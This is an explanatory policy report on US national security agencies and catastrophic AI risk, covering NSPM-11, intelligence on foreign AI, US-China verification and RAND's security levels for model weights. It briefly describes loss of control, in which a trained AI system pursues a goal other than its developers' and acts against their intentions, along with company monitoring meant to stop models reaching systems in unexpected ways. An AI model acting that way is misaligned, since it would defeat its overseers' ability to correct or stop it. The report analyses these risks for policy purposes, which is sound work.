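# Should US National Security Agencies Engage More with Catastrophic AI Risk? The Arguments For and Against

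## The agencies, the risks and what engagement can mean

US national security agencies collect foreign intelligence, fight wars, guard classified computer networks and pursue spies. They consist of the intelligence community, the Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) and the parts of Homeland Security, Justice, Energy and Commerce that do security work. Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes or enables harm on the scale of mass death or the collapse of vital systems. In June 2026 President Donald Trump gave the agencies a central role in federal AI policy, and in October he chose the Director of National Intelligence to lead a government-wide task force on AI.

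People who take catastrophic AI risk seriously disagree about whether the agencies' involvement is a good thing. The agencies have staff with security clearances, secret information and legal powers that civilian bodies lack. But they also work out of public view, measure themselves against foreign rivals and want AI for their own missions.

### Who does what

Responsibility for AI is scattered across the government. In June 2026 Horizon, an organisation that places technologists in federal offices, published a guide called *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* It lists eleven bodies that have some of this responsibility, counting the White House as one.

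The Director of National Intelligence oversees a group of intelligence agencies. The most relevant here are the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Their traditional task with any new technology is to assess what adversaries can build and how they intend to use it.

Network defence falls mainly to two agencies. The NSA, part of the Department of War, protects classified and military systems, and its director also leads US Cyber Command, which conducts the military's operations in cyberspace. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, protects most civilian federal networks and advises the operators of critical infrastructure in 16 sectors. CISA is the weaker of the two. Horizon reports that the agency lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting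 director.

The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigates network break-ins. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security must approve exports of technology with both civilian and military uses, and its AI work has focused mostly on chips and the machines that make them. Most of the nuclear and biological expertise is in the Energy Department, whose three weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) have classified buildings and specialists in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Department of War has a very large research budget and purchasing power as the military's main buyer.

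The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department's standards and measurement agency. It tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, under voluntary agreements with the companies that build them. Its remit covers capabilities that matter for security, including cyber and biology, and it has also evaluated foreign models such as China's DeepSeek V4. It does not run spies, prosecute crimes or buy weapons. Its standing fell in June 2026, when Executive Order 14409 set up classified tests of models' cyber capabilities but gave the standards agency only a consulting role. The companion memorandum on national security gave the Commerce Department no tasks. OpenAI and others in the industry publicly argued for a larger civilian role.

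### Three routes to catastrophe

The most familiar route is misuse. Someone who already wants to do great harm uses a model to get past a step that would otherwise have stopped them, such as designing a pathogen or finding a flaw in the software that runs a power grid. The danger depends on how capable the model is, how many people can use it and how well its safeguards work.

Loss of control can happen without anyone acting maliciously. Developers can't specify exactly what they want from an AI system, so training may leave it pursuing a slightly different goal from the one they intended. If the system is weak, this is a nuisance that they can correct, but a strong system might act against their intentions in ways they cannot stop.

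The last route to catastrophe is war. Armed forces are building AI into warning systems, weapons and command systems. An AI system could make an error, such as mistaking an exercise for an attack, and officers who have learned to trust its output could act on it before anyone checks. Two states could then exchange fire without either government having decided to. Competition adds to this danger because a state that fears falling behind has a reason to deploy systems early.

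The agencies are better suited to some of these routes than others. Misuse resembles work they already do, since weapons scientists know which steps in making a biological weapon are hard and the FBI knows how to find people. The agencies would be partly responsible for escalation, because the military would be operating the systems that fail. They are least suited to loss of control, because most people who understand how frontier models behave in training work at the companies, and a career spent studying foreign adversaries doesn't obviously prepare someone for a threat that doesn't come from one.

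The definition of catastrophe that has most shaped discussion in security circles comes from a 2024 primer by Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. *Catalyzing Crisis* ranks crises by how well a state can respond. Emergencies call for a local response and disasters for a regional one. A catastrophe demands the highest levels of state response, and its effects are at first unmanageable or mismanaged, with large losses of life or economic vitality. An existential event overwhelms every state's ability to respond and ends in human extinction or the irreversible collapse of civilisation.

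Drexel and Withers had practical reasons for separating catastrophic from existential risks. Writers often used the terms interchangeably, and the word "existential" started disputes among experts that drew attention away from nearer dangers. Catastrophic risks, they argued, are less speculative, and the capabilities behind them are closer to development. Many are also variants of dangers that already worry US officials, such as biological attack, nuclear escalation or financial meltdown, and a defence official can be responsible for biodefence without having an opinion about human extinction.

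The separation has a drawback that the primer does not dwell on. If risks are ranked by a state's ability to respond, the most serious are those for which a response would come too late, and an institution built around response may give these the least attention. Loss of control could fall into either category. A runaway system would be catastrophic if engineers shut it down after a week of damage, and might be existential if nobody could shut it down. It may be hard to tell at the start which is happening.

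In its June 2024 primer, CNAS held that deep learning systems did not yet significantly alter existing catastrophic risks in any one domain, at least in any obvious way. By the spring of 2026 that view was hard to defend for cyberattacks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the capabilities of Anthropic's model Mythos a "step function change", and Horizon records that he convened the heads of the largest banks on the day Anthropic announced it. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, expects a comparable moment in biology soon, though many others doubt it. The set of agencies now involved reflects a scare about hacking, and a scare about pathogens would bring in others.

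### Six degrees of engagement

"Engagement" can mean anything from reading papers to running a laboratory. It can be divided into six activities, ordered from least to most government control over AI development.

An agency can study the risk. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, Trump told the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing foreign AI technologies, uses and policies that threaten the United States. An agency can also advise, as the new task force on AI will when it makes recommendations on the federal government's role. Testing goes further because officials need access to the models. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA Director decides which models exceed a classified threshold of cyber capability. Protecting developers involves officials in the companies' security arrangements, and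 the NSA's AI Security Center has orders to build partnerships with willing companies for that purpose.

Agencies can also enforce limits without a company's consent. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict foreign access to one frontier model, going beyond its usual focus on hardware. The most extensive form of engagement is to direct or own AI development. The existing example falls far short of a state-run frontier laboratory. NSPM-11 allows agencies to "develop AI technologies internally" where security or mission needs rule out a commercial product.

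The ranking is based on power over developers, and more power does not always mean more danger. Partnerships to protect companies may include help with "personnel vetting", which could give security officials some influence over who works on frontier models, even though no law compels companies to accept the help. A published export rule is coercive, but the people it affects can see it and complain about it.

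All six activities differ from adopting AI as a tool. On 13 November 2026 the Department of War renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office, "super intelligence" being the administration's term for AI. According to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026), the office's mission is to enable an "SI-First" military. An office can succeed at that without learning anything about loss of control. Officials can also engage with AI risk without adopting AI; export officials, for example, can restrict a model that none of them has used.

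Adoption and engagement sometimes overlap. An agency that relies on AI has a reason to find out how it fails, and NSPM-11 requires that adopted systems be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, where "controllability" means the ability to monitor a system and correct it. But the two aims can conflict. The same memorandum orders agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system on which the armed forces depend, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects soldiers from a supplier that changes its mind during a war, but it also stops the supplier from shutting down a deployed model that begins to misbehave, and leaves that decision to the military.

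### An early version of the question

Some years earlier, a contributor to LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, asked whether it would be good or bad for key parts of the US military to take the danger of misaligned AI very seriously. The contributor was thinking of scientists at the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon body that deals with weapons of mass destruction, as well as career policy officials and the staff around the commander of US nuclear forces. The exchange took place in 2022 or later, since one reply recommends a paper from that year.

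The hoped-for benefits were money, public legitimacy, skill at keeping dangerous research secret, and a military that would be more careful in its own AI work. The fears were that a clumsy presentation might turn officials against the whole subject for years, and that even a successful one might produce a large, noisy programme that achieved nothing.

A commenter writing as Caleb W gave the first reply in favour, guessing that more national security engagement with AI risk would be good. The main reason was the "deployment problem", the question of what the holders of a very powerful system should do with it while less careful rivals catch up. The commenter thought any good answer would involve competition between states, information security and enforcement, which benefit from or require the security apparatus. The commenter added that the government might become a leading developer itself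 and should then understand the danger, and that bodies like the Defense Threat Reduction Agency had large budgets and a strong record of funding research.

Caleb W accepted that the ideas might get distorted on their way into government, but saw this as a problem to "manage and mitigate rather than give up on". Caleb W proposed that analysts and programme managers read the technical literature, then develop frameworks and triggers for deciding when an advanced system deserves regulatory attention, modelled on those in the nuclear sector. Another participant raised an objection from the strategist Thomas Schelling that if powerful Americans visibly care about preventing something, foreign governments can use that concern to demand concessions. Caleb W replied that it would be surprising if this side effect outweighed the benefit of caring about the goal.

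None of this rested on evidence, and the commenter called it a "guess". Still, the exchange set out most of the considerations that recur in later, better-informed arguments. It was wrong, or at least incomplete, about how engagement would come about. The participants imagined outsiders winning over a few thoughtful officials on misaligned AI. Instead, in 2026 the president issued orders after a shock in cybersecurity and with China in mind. One of the suggestions did come about in a narrow form. The classified cyber threshold in Executive Order 14409 is roughly the kind of trigger Caleb W described, though it measures hacking ability and has no regulatory duty attached.

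### How far engagement has gone

NSPM-11 is the broadest statement of what the agencies must do. Its main tasks, with deadlines counted from 5 June 2026, are these:

| Task | Who must do it | Deadline | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect and analyse foreign AI | Director of National Intelligence | None | Studying |
| Help willing companies secure their most advanced AI | War, Energy, the Director of National Intelligence, and the NSA through its AI Security Center | 3 October 2026 | Protecting |
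| Submit standard methods for testing AI in national security use | War through the NSA, and the Director of National Intelligence | 3 October 2026 | Testing |
| Write a joint strategy on AI risk management and baseline security | War, the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence | 3 October 2026 | Protecting the agencies' own systems |
| Update the directive on autonomy in weapons | War | 3 September 2026 | Rules for the military's own use |
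| Plan access to computing, including an AI test range | White House science and budget offices, with the agencies | 3 September 2026 | Adoption, some testing |
| Speed up the purchase of models from several vendors | War and the intelligence agencies | 3 October 2026 | Adoption |
| Apply AI to security missions through the Genesis Mission, a science programme | Energy | None | Adoption |
| Start a reserve of outside AI experts | Office of Personnel Management | 3 October 2026 | Staffing |

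The memorandum is mainly about adopting AI. It replaces a Biden-era memorandum on the same subject, and Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from putting cautious governance first to putting speed of adoption first. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), is more critical and says the text "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) gives more weight to the effort to protect AI systems against foreign theft and manipulation.

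The public text has notable omissions on catastrophic risk. It never uses the words "catastrophic" or "loss of control". Its definition of AI incident response covers degraded performance, lost or spilled data, malfunctions and hostile attacks, but does not explicitly mention a system that works well and pursues the wrong goal. The memorandum does order research into controllability, but the stated purpose is "fulfillment of mission requirements". A classified annex was due within 90 days and may go further.

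The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October 2026, has a wider brief. Jay Clayton, a former US attorney who became Director of National Intelligence in August, leads it, but some members come from outside national security. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three others: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds Vice President JD Vance and Bessent. The group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and is supposed to consult religious organisations and public interest groups as well as AI companies.

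Clayton has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should do about them. Counting from the announcement, the report is due about 1 February 2027, and it had not appeared by early December. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, which cites the Wall Street Journal, the charter has the Force review AI-related risks and the existing channels for reporting breaches and other incidents, then recommend stronger federal responses "under existing authorities". That phrase suggests a coordinating body with no new legal powers, and the administration has disclosed no budget for it. Clayton himself emphasizes the race, telling the Journal that "the risk of not being first is high."

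Other departments have begun to organise around the Force. The Justice Department, for instance, has created a task force to serve as its main point of contact, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

The Force's most concrete work so far concerns a voluntary accord that leading AI companies signed at the White House in late September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that its members met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 3 December and agreed on deadlines. By the end of December, each company should have an internal team and an external auditor to monitor model safety, and the companies should announce a process for monitoring the alignment of their models, so that these "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Minimum internal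 standards should follow by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have independent board committees review compliance by the same day. This work comes closer to addressing loss of control than anything in the public text of NSPM-11. But it depends on the companies' goodwill, and the auditors will work for the firms they audit.

Congress may now look harder at all of this. Associated Press' *Democrats win the US House and Senate* reports that the Democrats took both chambers in the November elections, and The Tribune's *Democrats flex congressional majorities as Trump accepts electoral losses* reports a Senate majority of at least 54 to 44. From January 2027 they can open investigations, demand documents and block nominees. Passing a law is harder, because Trump has promised vetoes and the Democrats are well short of the two-thirds they would need in the Senate to override one. They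 may have more influence through funding, because NSPM-11 makes its computing facilities and test range "subject to the availability of appropriations", and only Congress can appropriate money. Whether the new majority will focus on this is uncertain, since its leaders campaigned on prices and accountability and have many other things to investigate.

The forum contributor asked whether the security establishment should take AI risk seriously at all. The agencies already study foreign AI, and they have orders to test models and to help protect the companies that build them, mostly under presidential directives that a later president could revoke. The open questions are therefore which kinds of engagement they should expand or give up, which agency or civilian body should do each, and who outside the executive branch can see the work and correct it.

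## Gathering intelligence on foreign AI and checking international agreements

The case for having the agencies study foreign AI looks simple, and the work gives them no power over American developers. Chinese military laboratories keep their best work secret, as would a terrorist group using a model to design a pathogen. Until a foreign model is released and CAISI can test it, the government depends largely on intercepted messages and informants to learn about it.

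Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) make a strong version of this case in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, a Hoover Institution essay. Hostile states could train models on military or police data for purposes that no company would find profitable. American companies have little commercial reason to work out what such systems could do, and they lack the secret information needed to do it well.

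Companies see some things that the agencies miss. In April 2026, Andrew Lohn, who leads a research team on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, told a congressional commission on China about a Chinese attacker who linked about twenty AI models to carry out a series of attacks on real victims (*Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn, 2026). The public knows about this because the attacker used Anthropic's models and the company published what it found. If the attacker had run an open model on private computers, no AI company would have been watching. The agencies therefore have the greatest advantage in learning about systems that a state or group runs for itself, and about what its leaders intend to do with them.

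### How collection becomes an estimate

An analyst judging a foreign AI programme would start with what is hard to hide. Training a frontier model takes many advanced chips, so purchases, customs records and smuggling cases give a rough count of how many a country has. Satellite images can show large data centres, and the power lines and cooling equipment suggest how much electricity each one draws. Research papers and job moves show which laboratories have skilled researchers. Intercepted messages and informants may reveal plans. Released models are the most direct evidence, particularly when a developer publishes the weights, because anyone can download the model and test it.

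The analyst then has to judge capability from this fragmentary evidence. To estimate the computation used to train a model, the analyst multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the share of the time they are running and the length of the training run. If three of those figures are each wrong by a factor of two in the same direction, the estimate is wrong by a factor of eight. The analyst must also guess how efficiently the engineers turned computation into capability, and then assess what the government is likely to do with that capability.

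The estimate goes to people who can act on it. The president and the National Security Council may change policy towards the rival, export officials may tighten the rules on chips, and the NSA may warn a company that it is a target.

The most serious weakness in this process is that satellite images don't show improvements in algorithms. In *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), Noelle Camp and Michael Bachman of Sandia National Laboratories describe how observers widely thought that Chinese developers of language models were years behind. Then, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which matched American alternatives at lower cost and with less computing power. Someone who had only counted chips would have missed this progress, but careful reading of public material was enough to detect it. A month earlier,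 Zelikow and his co-authors had warned that belief in a large American lead was "too complacent", citing a published paper from the Chinese company Tencent and naming R1 among other impressive models.

Private ownership also makes intelligence gathering harder. Cold War analysts watched ministries and state arsenals, but much of the frontier AI work in both countries now happens in companies, which can change direction quickly and without a government order that analysts could intercept. To judge who is ahead, analysts also need to know what American companies have built but not released. Zelikow and colleagues wrote in 2024 that governments had neither the technical teams nor the infrastructure to evaluate hostile AI, and that companies were outbidding one another for the few people who could. NSPM-11 orders the creation of a reserve of outside experts, which may help if people with well-paid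 jobs agree to join.

### The Hoover agenda

The Hoover essay has well-connected authors. Philip Zelikow ran the staff of the commission on the September 11 attacks, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar heads the Carnegie Endowment, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Jason Matheny leads the RAND Corporation and once directed the intelligence community's research agency. The essay takes no position on how soon artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans at nearly all mental work, will arrive. It calls for governments to build a "base camp" from which they can at least evaluate the worst dangers.

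They would make the US government responsible for assessing what the worst people and governments could do with the most advanced models, including weapons or methods that nobody in the free world has thought of. The government would also assess the threat that people could lose control of a misaligned and highly capable model. These assessments would then guide countermeasures, much as studying a dangerous virus guides vaccine design.

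The most contentious part of the proposal is that government teams and their partners would build models "specifically designed, trained, and tested for their capacity to do terrible harm". The four authors argue that testing commercial models is not enough, because an enemy could retrain a model or design one from scratch. Building dangerous models would show what is possible and how such a project might be recognized from outside, perhaps by the data it needs or the equipment it orders. Intelligence collectors could then look for those signs abroad. The authors call the work morally challenging and want it regulated like research on the most extreme biological hazards.

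Such a laboratory is a sensible way to learn what to look for, but a foreign government that discovered it could not easily tell whether its purpose was defensive. Loss of control is also one of the two main threats in the agenda, yet the detailed programme of work is mostly about misuse and hostile design. The main exception is a proposal that governments prepare options for when AI systems begin to speed up their own improvement.

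Zelikow and his co-authors want a coalition of states to do all this, partly for practical reasons. The hardware supply chain outside China runs through the United States, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Israel, and frontier companies recruit from all over the world. They argue that enough of those recruits must believe their work makes many countries safer rather than serving only one. Ordinary national security habits would get in the way, especially export controls on military technology. They would start from the partnership between the British and American AI safety institutes, and they advise against automatically giving the task to the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries. China would stay outside the core group but could join wider discussions of safety.

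In 2024 both governments preferred to keep their civilian institutes in the lead, and the essay was reluctant to question that choice. The United States has since put the NSA ahead of CAISI, its renamed civilian institute, in classified cyber testing. It has thus adopted much of the essay's concern with hostile capability but dropped the civilian leadership that the essay suggested might hold a coalition together.

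### Which race China is running

Analysts can learn what a rival is able to do by counting its chips and testing its models, but they learn much less about what it wants, which Lohn thinks Americans are prone to misjudge. He told the commission that American companies are racing to build the most capable systems regardless of cost, in the hope of an AGI that improves itself and gives its owner a runaway advantage. China appears to be racing to get its models widely used. Its companies give away models that are good enough for many purposes, which undercuts American services and weakens the leverage the United States would have as the world's supplier.

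Lohn's evidence is mostly examples of China rejecting American technology. China's internet controls block American AI services that the American companies also withhold. When Washington loosened its chip controls, China bought none of the newly permitted chips, according to the commerce secretary in April 2026. A government desperate to reach AGI first would presumably have bought them. Lohn infers that the Communist Party would accept shortages to build a domestic industry, and that it fears depending on technology that a foreign power could cut off or tamper with.

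Lohn himself gives some of the evidence on the other side. Chinese companies have smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips, and the leading American developers accuse Chinese developers of training copies on their models' output. He calls the incentives "mixed". Even if Chinese companies are racing for market share, the country's armed forces may be racing for military speed. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, said in VOA's report *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the People's Liberation Army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries.

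Even the size of the gap depends on what one measures. Lohn puts Chinese models about half a year behind the American leaders. In November 2026 Bessent said that China was "probably many years behind" in chips. Both could be right, but an official who heard only the first estimate would have a very different sense of urgency from one who heard only the second.

If American officials wrongly believe that Beijing is racing to build AGI, they have a reason to cut short safety testing and to dismiss limits that China might have accepted. The United States would be taking risks to win a race that China had not entered, while Chinese models spread through the markets it had neglected. American officials overestimated the Soviet Union in a similar way during the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. The opposite mistake would also be dangerous. If Chinese leaders decided to pursue AGI after seeing what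 Anthropic's Mythos could do, and Washington still believed they were racing for reach, the United States would be unprepared and perhaps bound by an agreement that only it was keeping. Lohn's reading rests on public behaviour. Intelligence agencies could improve on it by secretly learning what Chinese leaders tell each other, although this is among the hardest things for any agency to discover, and some theoretical work suggests that knowing a rival's progress can itself raise the danger.

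### What an AI agreement would need checked

Spying has also helped enemies cooperate. Cold War arms control relied on "national technical means", the treaty term for a state's own satellites and sensors. Satellites that had helped military planners find targets could also be used to count missile launchers and check compliance. In their 1972 agreements on missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's use of these systems or hide weapons from them.

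States were also more willing to sign agreements if they could detect violations from outside the other country. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could expect to detect a violation. It left out underground tests because the two governments could not agree on inspections.

An AI agreement might contain several kinds of promise, and they differ greatly in how much a satellite or sensor could reveal:

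| Promise | What someone would have to check | What a state could see from outside |
|---|---|---|
| A cap on large data centres | The size and power supply of each site | A good deal, since buildings, power lines and cooling equipment are visible |
| A limit on advanced chips | How many chips a country has, and where | Some of it, through trade records and informants; smuggled and home-made chips are harder to count |
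| No training beyond an agreed level | What the chips are computing | Very little, since a site may look much the same whether it is training a model or serving customers |
| Safety tests before release | Whether developers ran the tests and acted on the results | Only the released model, after the event |
| Human control of nuclear or major military decisions | Software and orders inside the command system | Almost nothing without an intercept or an informant |
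| Prompt warning of serious incidents | Whether the other side knew and kept quiet | Sometimes, if the effects reach foreign networks |

Outside observation works best for limits on buildings and hardware. By the reasoning behind the 1963 test ban, a cap on computing power would therefore be the natural place to start. The cap would become less effective each year as better algorithms let engineers get more from the same hardware, so the two governments would have to keep lowering it.

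Breaking into a laboratory's network would reveal more, but it is a poor substitute for a satellite because an intruder who can read the records of a training run may also be able to sabotage it, and the victim can't tell which was intended. The 1972 agreements protected national technical means only when a state used them consistently with international law. To check promises about software, governments would probably need each other's consent to inspectors, shared tests or devices built into the hardware. Lohn discusses a proposal to collect location data from chips to catch smugglers. The same data could help count chips under an agreement, if Beijing trusted American-designed hardware to report nothing else.

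Zelikow and colleagues doubt that arms control is a good template. Companies control the technology, governments have not worked out their own relations with those companies, and earlier successes depended on each side understanding the other's strategic needs. The United States and the Soviet Union took eighteen years to reach the 1963 treaty, and did so only after the worst of their confrontation had passed. This is a good reason to expect slow progress, and also a reason to start learning early which forms of monitoring would work.

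Camp and Bachman are more hopeful. They work at Sandia, a weapons laboratory that also has staff whose job is international cooperation. Its Cooperative Monitoring Center brings together specialists from different countries to work on technology for monitoring agreements. They propose that the center find topics on military AI that both the US and Chinese governments could accept, study whether an international AI body would serve American interests, and help run unofficial dialogues. They counted at least eight such US-China dialogues on AI since 2022, only two of which focused on the safety of frontier models. Most participants came from foreign policy or military backgrounds, and few were engineers. One useful product was a shared glossary of AI terms, which inspectors would need before they could discuss whether an agreement had been violated.

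The obstacles they list are mostly political. Commercial competition makes the American and Chinese governments wary of limiting their companies. China wants the United Nations to lead on AI governance, while American governments have preferred smaller groups of allies, and the two sides differ over human rights and state sovereignty. Their talks achieved little before 2025. Official talks in Geneva in May 2024 ended with each side criticising the other in public. The one substantial result came that November, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed not to give AI control of nuclear weapons.

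### The US-China channel

The Trump administration restarted the talks in 2026, after Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to open a formal dialogue. China's foreign ministry confirmed the agreement (South China Morning Post, 2026). The first round took place in September, during trade talks in the United States. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive", diplomatic language that discloses little.

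When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue and a separate channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a report on ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both official statements, which match closely except in their name for the technology.

Bessent described the plans in a speech on 10 November. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that no one had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. An official who receives a warning has to judge whether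 it is true, and one considering sending a warning has to weigh what it would reveal about American systems or sources. Whoever staffs the channel, intelligence agencies would have to help with both decisions.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Bessent went further the next day, saying the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he refers at one point to "any military decisions" and at another to a "major military operation", which would be a much narrower promise. VOA noted that no written statement from the talks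 included the agreement, so there is no text from which to tell which he meant, and nothing precise enough for an intelligence agency to check.

Another round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on the website of Taiwan's United Daily News. It is unclear whether the round took place as planned.

### Whether rivalry comes first

A sceptic would say that agencies built to beat foreign rivals will use anything they learn for that purpose, and will treat cooperation as a cover for collecting intelligence. The agencies' orders lend this some support, because NSPM-11's instruction to study foreign AI is about threats, and none of the main tasks in its public text concerns verifying an agreement. An intelligence officer with those orders would report a new Chinese cyber model at once, but might ignore evidence that a Chinese laboratory had improved its safety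 testing. Over time, the president would be told about threats from China but not about opportunities to cooperate.

The events of November suggest that the problem extends beyond the intelligence agencies. Bessent, a Treasury official, leads the American side of the dialogue, and trade negotiators on both sides coordinate most AI issues, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai that cites Reuters. Yet on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. China objected publicly, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed the new curbs among the threats to the détente. Economic officials were negotiating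 with China and restricting it in the same week, so moving the work out of the intelligence agencies would not by itself put cooperation first.

Arms control offers the better answer to the sceptic. Soviet and American agencies were never neutral, and their satellites always served war planning. They could still verify treaties, because war planners and negotiators can both use a count of launchers, and political leaders decided that they wanted it for both purposes. Counts of data centres and chips could serve both purposes too, though the export controls that make China hide its chip purchases also make an accurate count harder. The agencies lack instructions to do this work. A president who wanted an agreement would have to order them to collect intelligence on Chinese safety practice as well as Chinese threats, and to work out with laboratories like Sandia which promises they could check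 before American diplomats offered to sign them.

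## Protecting AI models and research from theft

American agencies try to find out what foreign AI laboratories are doing, and foreign agencies have the same reasons to watch American laboratories. Foreign agencies may also obtain the models themselves, because a spy who copies a model's weights has the model and doesn't need to build it, unlike a spy who photographs a missile.

### What a thief could take

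Weights are the obvious target because they contain the results of all the expensive work. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) puts the reported cost of training GPT-4 at $78 million. It estimates that a thief could run a stolen model for less than half a cent per thousand tokens (short pieces of text).

A stolen copy would also lack the filters that a developer runs alongside its models. In 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public but limited Mythos 5 to invited users because of its hacking ability. An outside analysis, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that the two models have identical weights and that Fable 5 just has broader filters against dangerous requests. Anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore have Mythos 5 too.

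Research methods are harder to protect than model weights because some can be described in a few sentences, which an engineer can memorize. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up for RAND, reports that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. On that trend, a developer two years behind on methods would need about eight times as much computing power for the same result. But a stolen method is of little use without the chips, data and engineers to apply it, whereas stolen weights can be used immediately.

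In distillation, a developer collects a large number of another model's answers and trains its own model to imitate them. This requires no break-in, and the developer may look like an ordinary paying customer. However, the developer never gets the original model's weights and usually ends up with a weaker model.

Any of these could give a dangerous capability to people the developer would have refused. Theft could also wipe out the lead of a developer that was taking time over safety tests, leaving it much less reason to keep doing so. Such leads may already be short. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro, whose weights anyone can download, was about as good at cyber tasks as an Anthropic model released five months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI cautioned that open models might not repeat the more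 recent jump by Mythos Preview, an earlier Mythos model. If they do, protecting weights would delay the spread of dangerous capabilities by months rather than years.

### RAND's five levels

The RAND researchers interviewed more than thirty experts, including six government specialists in information security. They sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, then described the defences that would probably stop each class. Every security level (SL) includes the measures of the levels below it.

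| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers with no particular target | Standard commercial security products and logins |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Industry best practice everywhere; weights only on guarded, monitored servers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies and disloyal employees | Tight limits on access to weights, software that makes copying difficult, two independent layers of defence |
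| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups, which can mount over a hundred a year | Limits built into hardware, vetting of investors, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Weights on an isolated network except when serving users, protection equal to that for top secret intelligence, eight independent layers |

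The largest practical jump is from SL3 to SL4. RAND lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, eight of which are probably feasible for states but not for criminals or insiders. A company with excellent defences against criminals may never have had to consider those eight.

In 2024 RAND judged that no company could yet reach SL5 and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. Commercial models have to serve millions of users over the internet, and no existing product could protect their weights from a determined state while they did so. RAND defines SL5 as security that could plausibly be claimed to stop most top-priority operations, so even a company that reached it could still have its weights stolen.

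These levels are based on expert opinion, and the experts disagreed most about the highest levels. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system would seriously hinder a state's highest-priority operation. Public evidence can't settle the disagreement, since many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of advanced state attacks they knew about had never become public.

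### Where the laboratories stand

Laboratories do not publish their security levels, according to *Security*, a talk hosted by the research group FAR.AI. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an outside assessment, puts the frontier companies at roughly SL3, which would protect them against criminals but not leading states. In early 2025 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, told the White House that no AI training data centre had reached SL4, although one could probably do so within a few years.

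In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated on 19 October 2026, Anthropic says it hopes to remain well protected against most attackers who try to steal model weights, but cannot promise a particular level of protection against future attackers. It aims to complete a strong majority of a long list of security improvements by July 2027. But it also thinks its models could automate the work of large research teams as early as the start of 2027. If so, the models would become far more valuable to a thief months before the improvements are due.

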